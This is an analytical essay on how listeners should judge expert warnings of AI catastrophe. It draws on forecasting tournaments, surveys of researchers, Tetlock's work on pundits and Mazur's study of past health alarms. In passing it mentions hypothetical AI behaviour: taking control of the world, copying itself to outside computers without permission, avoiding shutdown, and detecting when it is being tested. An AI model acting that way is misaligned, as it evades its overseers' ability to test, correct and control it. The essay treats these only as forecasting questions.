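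Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders have trouble detecting them. For example, researchers competing for money might habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is. Marcus thinks people who warn of AI doom have raised perhaps a billion dollars, so it is fair to suspect this bias, but a novice can't measure its effect. Taking away the money wouldn't make everyone objective either. The philosopher Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

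#### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't check it today, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can conclude that the person knows something, without understanding how they know it.

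This method doesn't work for extinction, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, and if one happened, no novice would be left to check. Every forecast of survival has come true so far, but those forecasts would have come true even if the danger had been growing. The method works better for nearer claims. By January 2028 people will be able to see whether AI is out of control, although Coxon said only that it "could" be, so he can claim he was right either way.

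Both sides can point to the other's failed predictions. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that doomers' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong". But Mock's complaint is largely that they misjudged how politicians would behave, not how the technology would develop. AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* recalls that in February 2023 the writer Ted Chiang took ChatGPT's failure at arithmetic beyond two digits as a sign that it didn't understand mathematics, a judgement that now looks wrong. Examples like these can't establish which side is more reliable. That would take a systematic count of forecasts, including forgotten ones.

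### Keeping only the comfortable parts

Sorting a warning this way lets listeners believe whatever suits them. An investor could accept Coxon's prediction that AI will "revolutionize any field overnight" and dismiss the danger as outside Coxon's expertise. Someone who already dislikes the labs could accept that they are reckless and dismiss the idea that they are building anything powerful. Even Marcus's verdict fits a view he held long before he had heard of Coxon, that forecasts of imminent human-level AI were far too early. He may well be right, but a sceptic who finds that the credible parts of a warning are exactly the parts he already believed should recheck his reasoning.

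The best protection against discounting only the unwelcome claims is to ask first what the speaker could have known. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He knows current models well, so his reassurance deserves some weight. But it also depends on an assumption about how capable a system would have to be to kill everyone, and critics say he has no expertise on that subject. It would be inconsistent for them to trust his judgement on it only when he is reassuring.

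A listener also cannot completely separate the report that researchers are afraid from their forecast. If many researchers who work with these systems every day are afraid of them, that is some evidence that the systems are dangerous, unless the researchers would be just as afraid of safe systems. Marcus believes the report and rejects the forecast, which is consistent because he gives a reason, that the researchers' expertise is too narrow. A listener without such a reason should treat the fear as some evidence of danger, even if copying has made that evidence weak.

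Discounting each part of a warning separately can also make the catastrophe look less likely than it should. Suppose a listener who distrusts Hubinger halves the probability that AI will advance quickly enough, the probability that it would then take control, and the probability that everyone would die if it did. Together the three cuts reduce the overall estimate from 10 per cent to 1.25 per cent. If distrust of Hubinger is the only reason for all three, the listener has counted one doubt three times. Each further cut needs its own reason, such as a biologist's evidence that some people would survive any engineered virus.

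## Whether knowledge of AI improves judgement about catastrophe

Marcus rejects the lab researchers' forecast because he considers their expertise too narrow. This is partly a claim about how well they predict, which forecasters can test. If knowledge of AI improves judgement about catastrophe, people who have it should predict better than able people who lack it, at least on questions whose answers are now known. Since 2022 researchers have collected forecasts from both groups and begun to score them.

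### Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, argued in teams and revised their numbers. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, so on distant questions it paid people for correctly predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

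Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

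The roughly 30 AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. They were still far less worried than Hubinger, since their median estimate for 2050 was only about 1 per cent. Participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some would surely give different numbers now.

The superforecasters and experts seem to have disagreed mostly about what would happen once very advanced AI existed, rather than about how far AI would get this century. After the tournament the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster raised the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and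 the median expert raised it from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

The teams' written arguments support the same conclusion, because they were mostly about subjects AI researchers have no special knowledge of. Doubters wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to go, and that humans would defend themselves. Others listed engineered germs, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

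Few participants changed their minds, although they had four months and a financial reason to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence. They suspect that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed, because they wouldn't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for a very long time. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts somewhat against the most worried participants, but superforecasters who gave very low probabilities were equally safe from embarrassment.

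There are also more mundane explanations. One reader pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. A participant doubted that written comment threads were adequate for discussing such complicated subjects.

Another result makes it harder to attribute the experts' worry to their knowledge of AI. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear dangers. Knowing how language models work is no reason to expect nuclear war, so part of the worry probably comes from a general disposition to see the world as dangerous. That disposition can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

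The people who were best at predicting others' answers also gave lower estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, closer to the superforecasters' figure than to other AI experts'. Hadshar also warns that the superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, and that they scored well mainly by predicting one another. Predicting friends' answers well doesn't necessarily require any knowledge of what will happen by 2100.

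### What the two sides disagreed about

The institute next tried a more intensive discussion with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

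Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4, so they were responding to the news more than to the sceptics.

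The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the 20 per cent figure does not represent the views of AI experts in general. The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrower than usual. It covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a future in which machines permanently control billions of surviving people.

The two groups had not simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. They didn't disagree about whether powerful AI was coming, either. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about four other things:

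- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

People who work on AI learn about the speed of progress and the goals that training produces. So if the concerned group was right on all four points, its members can have learned only some of them from their work.

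Their outlooks also differed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as the humans whose spread led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. By that standard, the Hugging Face break-in ought to impress a sceptic more than any essay about superintelligence. Neither outlook is technical knowledge, and people could hold either one whether or not they had trained a model.

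Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the most informative was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving 95 per cent of the disagreement.

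The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group at 40 per cent. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Participants could give a low estimate for this century and still take the risk seriously. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and in the 2022 tournament both superforecasters and experts wanted AI to receive the largest share of any extra money for preventing catastrophes.

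### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

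| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four results aren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models was behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore make the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better look too strong. A ratio of three or four is a fairer summary.

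The results on climate technology suggest another explanation, which is that specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

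The experts' better record of predicting AI progress is also weak evidence that they judge extinction risk better. Had superforecasters foreseen the Olympiad gold medal, they might have expected AGI sooner, but their estimate of the risk rose to only 1 per cent even when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. A critic can therefore accept that AI researchers are better at predicting test scores without giving their P(doom) any extra weight.

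The institute checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. It split participants four ways by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant relationship with their estimates for any danger. The test is weak, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and participants differed so little in accuracy that a relationship would be hard to detect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public but, as individuals, neither did better than a simple formula that continued the current trend.

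Other contests don't consistently favour the experts. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they underestimated progress. They underestimated it again in his contest for 2023, but AI experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In mid-2022 machine-learning researchers also expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

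Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what lab leaders say about imminent superintelligence. So most people who know a good deal about AI don't share the lab leaders' expectations. This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the panel has itself been too cautious. At the end of 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating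 progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. The panel predicted when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Generalists seem able to learn how fast AI is progressing by watching it, and seeing new models early gives insiders at most a short lead.

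Experts' repeated underestimates of AI are a good reason to reject the claim that AI researchers always exaggerate what their machines will do. They don't show that experts are underestimating the danger too, so they give no reason to raise Hubinger's ten per cent. Faster progress means a dangerous system might exist sooner, but it doesn't show that such a system would want to kill anyone, or could.

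### Whether study causes concern

The term "AI expert" covers people who study very different things. Yampolskiy's complaint that developers are not experts in AI safety suggests testing whether researchers who know the safety arguments are more worried than those who don't. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Most were academics who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

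Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Twenty-one per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which does not match these results. Fifty-eight per cent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and a third were unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself.

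People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. However, the relationship was usually weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

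Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. His figures are compatible with that, but they would fit equally well if fear led people to learn about AI, since someone already frightened of it has a reason to read about how it might go wrong and will pick up the vocabulary. A third factor could also produce both the knowledge and the fear. For example, a student who joins a safety reading group because her friends are in it may acquire the terms and the worry together. People who can explain what a planet in the seventh house means are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this is not evidence that astrology is true.

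The way Field found his respondents makes the problem worse. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship that he belonged to. There were fewer than a dozen of them, but they were much more worried than everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, while the academics' was 3.27. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity scores varied about as much as opinions about risk. This group alone would then produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, almost as strong as the one Field found, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether this happened.

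His survey included an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't discuss catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers are calm only because they haven't encountered the arguments, since participants read for only five minutes and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

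A proper experiment would randomly assign machine-learning students to a term's course on AI safety or another subject, then ask them a year later how worried they were about AI catastrophe. If the safety students were more worried, the course would have caused it, but they might still be wrong, because a course can persuade people of false things. Researchers would have to score both groups' predictions to find out whether study improves judgement.

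### Who answers, and who enters the field

In principle, surveys of the whole profession avoid relying on a few enthusiasts. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best known. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and describes it as the largest of its kind. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Hubinger's ten per cent is therefore not unusual among published AI researchers, although he was talking about the next decade and they were considering advanced AI whenever it might arrive.

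Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and so promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task.

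That assumption matters. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that such machines will exist, and a 5 per cent chance that they would end humanity if they did, has an overall estimate of 2.5 per cent, so quoting the 5 per cent as that person's P(doom) doubles it. But Dietterich's complaint goes too far if it means that nobody should ask about extinction. People running a survey can't find out how many researchers fear extinction without mentioning it, and respondents were free to write zero.

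There is better evidence that wording affects the answers. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for automating every occupation at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The public seems even more sensitive to wording. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the tournament's announcement, thought the format would affect experts less because most had already formed a view. Even a thousandth of that effect would explain much of the gap between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent, so somebody ought to repeat the experiment with AI researchers.

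*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, as another weakness of expert surveys. The review also mentions a historical tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, and the date of 2047 was within that range in 2023, at 24 years away. Asking the same people repeatedly, as the institute does with its panel, at least shows who changes their mind and when.

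Dietterich's refusal also affects the result, since every sceptic who declines leaves a larger share of worried people in the sample. About 14 per cent of those invited took part. According to Scientific American, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That is roughly 1,400 people, or 7 per cent of everyone AI Impacts had asked. If everyone who didn't respond was unworried, the true share would be 7 per cent, and if they were all worried it would be 93 per cent. Neither extreme is believable, because most people ignore surveys out of boredom or lack of time. But the number of respondents, however large, doesn't show where the true share falls between those limits.

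Selection also happens before any survey goes out, when people decide what to work on. Someone who believes AI could end humanity has a strong reason to become a safety researcher, so many safety researchers would fear catastrophe even if they had learned nothing from their work. About 42 per cent of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The two groups' forecasts may differ partly because more of the experts had heard the arguments for concern from friends.

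Selection also makes some groups calmer. People who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, or may leave, as Coxon did, and the colleagues who remain are less afraid on average. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which experts a journalist calls. A safety team is probably more worried than a neutral person with the same knowledge would be, and a team that builds models may be less worried. Fear is more informative in people who joined a lab to build products, and would rather not be afraid, than in people who joined because they were afraid. Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger on alignment, so on this point Coxon's fear is stronger evidence, even though he is the more junior of the two.

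### Hinton and the radiologists

Critics who want to show that experts misjudge the effects of AI often cite Hinton, who told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

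He had combined a prediction about how well software would read medical images with an assumption that hospitals would have no use for radiologists once it was good enough. As a computer scientist, he had grounds for the prediction about software. To make the one about hospitals, he needed to know what else radiologists do all day, who is liable when a machine misses a tumour, and how slowly health systems change. Ball and Marcus accuse the warners of making this kind of mistake about extinction.

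A listener can estimate how much Hinton's failed forecast should matter. Suppose a careful forecaster who calls something obvious is wrong one time in ten, and an overconfident one is wrong five times in ten. The failure is then five times as likely if Hinton is overconfident as it is if he is careful. A listener who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 83 per cent sure that he is overconfident when he calls things obvious. That figure is too high, because critics picked this forecast for having failed, and they could also have picked his decades of confidence in neural networks, which proved justified.

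Hinton's failed prediction is a reason to distrust him when he is certain or gives a date, but it is less damaging to his hedged answer on *Newsnight*. If the harm depends on institutions handing their work over to machines, hospitals are a good precedent, and the handover will probably be slower than AI researchers expect. The precedent is less relevant to an AI system acting against people's wishes, which would not have to wait for an institution's approval.

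AI experts don't always underestimate what their systems can do and overestimate how much the world will change as a result. The tournament and the radiologists both fit that pattern, but other forecasts don't. In December 2024 the blog Planned Obsolescence recorded predictions for the following year. They turned out somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue, the reverse of that pattern. These predictions cover one forecaster's year, and the radiologist example is a single remark, so neither proves much.

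### Forecasts that would settle the question

The evidence so far covers forecasts of test scores, which insiders sometimes predicted better, and of extinction, where nobody can say whose forecasts are better. A useful study would ask forecasters to predict events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as whether a model will copy itself to outside computers without permission, whether an AI-designed germ will work in a laboratory, or how quickly a government will act after a serious incident. It would then score the answers separately for people who build models, safety researchers, biologists, security specialists and generalists.

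Part of this is under way. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve in 2030, including the one about METR and dangerous capabilities. A tournament question on whether Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists also resolves that year. Experts gave it 9 per cent and superforecasters 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round of its panel, which asked about smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a yearly survey that anyone can enter.

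Such a comparison would need far fewer forecasts than the enormous numbers Narayanan and Kapoor calculated for detecting a bias about very rare events. Suppose that, on a series of independent questions, one group always says 9 per cent and the other 1 per cent. If the events happen 9 per cent of the time, about 25 questions would on average be enough to favour the first group by 20 to 1, and if they happen 1 per cent of the time, about 50 would favour the second group as strongly. Real questions overlap, so the comparison would take more of them, but a panel that asks new ones every month could ask enough within a few years.

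If the scores showed that AI researchers did best on how models behave but no better than anyone else on germs, security and governments, listeners would have evidence for trusting Hubinger on alignment while ignoring his figure for extinction. If the researchers also did best on subjects outside their field, the critics' main argument would be much weaker. And if the worried forecasters in every profession had expected disasters that didn't happen, it would be reasonable to discount their estimates of the largest disaster as well.

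## Whether a grand manner is a sign of error

Those scores will take years to arrive, and until then most listeners will judge the warnings partly by how they sound. A grand manner, like a speaker's interests, should be weighed by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of well-founded warnings that sound grandiose divided by the share of unfounded ones that do. A warning is well-founded if the danger is real, whether or not the disaster then happens. The further the ratio falls below one, the more the manner counts against the speaker.

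The figures in this example are illustrative. A listener hears 100 warnings and gives each a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and so expects about 20 to be sound and 80 unsound. If half of the sound warnings and 70 per cent of the unsound ones are grandiose, there are 10 sound and 56 unsound grandiose warnings. A grandiose warning then has a 10 in 66 chance of being sound, or about 15 per cent. If instead 20 per cent of the sound warnings and 60 per cent of the unsound ones are grandiose, the chance is 4 in 52, or about 8 per cent. If grandiosity is equally common in both groups, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

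By the same arithmetic, a plain manner must count in a warning's favour. With shares of 50 and 70 per cent, 10 of the 34 plainly spoken warnings are sound, or about 29 per cent. So a listener who marks Coxon down for "gambling with our lives" should also mark Pachocki up for asking more soberly for "extreme caution", because a listener who only marks warnings down will end up too sceptical.

The size of the claim is probably almost useless for telling mistaken warnings from correct ones, since every warning of extinction makes an enormous claim. Speakers differ much more in how certain, self-important or vague they are, so any useful sign of error is more likely to be found in those traits.

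### When the listener has checked the argument

An expert's grand manner should count for less once a listener has checked the argument. Careless people may tend both to reason badly and to talk grandly, so a grand manner may be a sign of bad reasoning. But a listener who already knows that the reasoning holds up learns little more from the manner.

In another invented example, 18 of the 20 sound warnings and 24 of the 80 unsound ones, from the same hundred, rest on arguments that survive a check. Whether or not the danger is real, 40 per cent of speakers with good arguments sound grandiose, as do 80 per cent of those with bad arguments. A listener who knows only that a speaker sounds grandiose should lower the chance that the warning is sound from 20 to about 14 per cent. A listener who checks the argument and finds it good should raise the chance to 18 in 42, or about 43 per cent, and should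 not adjust it for the speaker's manner.

Checks on a speaker's claims are rarely complete. The speaker may have left out awkward evidence, and a listener who can't tell what is missing may reasonably take bluster as a hint that something is. But once outside researchers have checked Coxon's statement that models can detect when someone is testing them, his tone should hardly matter to anyone who reads their results.

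### Pundits with one big idea

The best-known evidence that a grand manner goes with error comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years scoring experts' forecasts. According to Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong*, Tetlock studied 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits and at first could not find what made some more accurate than others. Doctorates, policy experience, access to classified information and political leaning made no difference, but fame did: "the more feted by the media, the worse a pundit's accuracy".

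The experts' accuracy also varied with how they thought. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes" for those who know many things and adjust as they go. The foxes did significantly better, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Hedgehogs also predict too much change, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name.

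Tetlock's experts were poor forecasters in general. Most questions had three possible answers, and Lehrer, who interviewed Tetlock for *Wired*, writes that the pundits on average chose the right one less than 33 per cent of the time. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they still easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Collins also says that knowing a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy, which counts against taking an insider's assurance as a sign of knowledge.

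Tetlock gave an example of overconfidence in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). Before the American election of 2016, which Hillary Clinton lost, the best political experts gave her about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the most overconfident gave her 95 or 98 per cent. Under the Brier rule, where lower is better, the 70 per cent forecast scored 0.49 and the others 0.90 and 0.96. One election can't prove that anyone was overconfident, because events with a 95 per cent chance should fail to happen one time in twenty. But over many forecasts, people who often claim near-certainty and are often wrong score much worse than people who admit doubt.

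Famous experts tend to forecast worse, probably because the media choose experts who sound confident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants attention should not be diffident. The economist John Kay argues that politicians, journalists and business leaders demand the traits that make hedgehogs forecast badly, such as a single clear view. On this account, a confident manner brings experts fame, and the fame itself doesn't make them worse forecasters.

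That makes Tetlock's result hard to apply to the people who warn about AI. Hinton owed his reputation to research on neural networks, although his confident forecast about radiologists would have fitted the pattern. Coxon was unknown until his warning made him famous, so nobody had picked him to be a pundit. Marcus comments on AI regularly, so he is more like the people Tetlock studied than Coxon is. Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, looks like a hedgehog, a person with one big idea, but so does someone who has believed for as long that fears about new technology always come to nothing.

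Even a pessimist who spoke calmly would have done badly by Tetlock's measures. Swedroe's *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* reports that Tetlock found optimists tended to be more accurate than pessimists. But Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the 1980s, and the Cold War then ended without a nuclear exchange, which favored the optimists. Hedgehogs tended to expect too much change, whereas AI forecasters have more often expected too little, as both experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament.

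### The words that accurate forecasters use

Tetlock's categories describe how people think, which a listener has to guess from what they say. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied forecasters' wording. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by accuracy on 441 yes-or-no questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where people can explain their predictions, and adjusted for how hard each person's questions were. They then compared about 6,600 explanations by the 500 best forecasters with about 6,000 by the 500 worst.

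The best forecasters expressed uncertainty more often and used less emotional language. They wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47, and more often cited numbers, quoted outside sources and referred to past events. The worst used words such as "now", "will" and "soon" more often. Talking about oneself was not a sign of poor forecasting. The best forecasters used "I" and "my" slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

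Zong and colleagues also trained programs to tell the two groups apart by their writing alone. The programs were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If they were equally accurate on both groups, writing they classed as a bad forecaster's came from one 70 per cent of the time. If the same held for warnings, the likelihood ratio would be 3 to 7, which would lower the listener's 20 per cent to about 10. Few listeners could do as well from one thread on X, since the programs learned from hundreds of known examples and could use all of a forecaster's explanations.

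By these standards, the warners are a mixed group. Hinton's "Nobody knows how to estimate it" resembles what good forecasters write, and Hubinger gave a number and admitted the chance was well below 50%. Coxon wrote "could", but in strongly emotional language. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the flat certainty of the weaker forecasters. But people explaining a forecast on a site that scores them have different aims from people trying to alarm the public, and a careful thinker who writes calmly on such a site may write urgently for the public.

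None of this research covers technical experts who warn of disaster. Tetlock scored political and economic forecasts, and Zong and colleagues studied geopolitical questions and forecasts of company earnings. Their findings make it plausible that certainty and emotion also correlate with error in warnings about technology, but the correlation there could be much stronger or weaker.

### Old alarms about health and the environment

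Allan Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reviewed in Resources under the same title, addresses the question much more directly. Mazur, of Syracuse University, re-examined 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Edward Lawless had picked the cases in the 1970s, and Mazur judged them using what had been learned in the generation since. He concluded that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, then looked for early signs that could have distinguished the two groups.

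Mazur counted a warning as hyped if its sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get it more coverage. He found that hyped warnings were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest. This finding is the nearest thing to a measured likelihood ratio for a warning's manner, and it implies a ratio of about one.

With only 31 cases, however, Mazur could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half of valid warnings and 70 per cent of mistaken ones were hyped, he would have expected about 9 of the 18 and 9 of the 13, a gap that chance alone often produces. He would probably have noticed a larger difference, such as 20 and 60 per cent, or about 4 of the 18 and 8 of the 13. His result is a fair reason to doubt that hype is a strong sign of error, but hype could still be a weak one. Scientists can also sound grandiose without seeking publicity, or seek it in sober language.

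Mazur did find that warnings proved valid more often when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a campaign group. They also proved valid more often when they appeared on their own than amid a run of other alarms. Coxon's warning had neither advantage. It reached the public through a personal thread that campaigners spread, two months after the attack on Hugging Face had made people afraid of AI.

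Rachel Carson was a writer, not a working research scientist, when she attacked the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962). Her readers still remembered other alarms, including a false one about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. According to *Scientist as messenger*, an account by the environmental health group SEHN, chemical companies campaigned against her by portraying her as a hysterical crusader and an unqualified messenger. An employee of one company put on a white coat to dispute her book on television. Her critics thus attacked both her manner and her expertise, much as critics of Coxon do. DDT did turn out to harm a wide range of wildlife.

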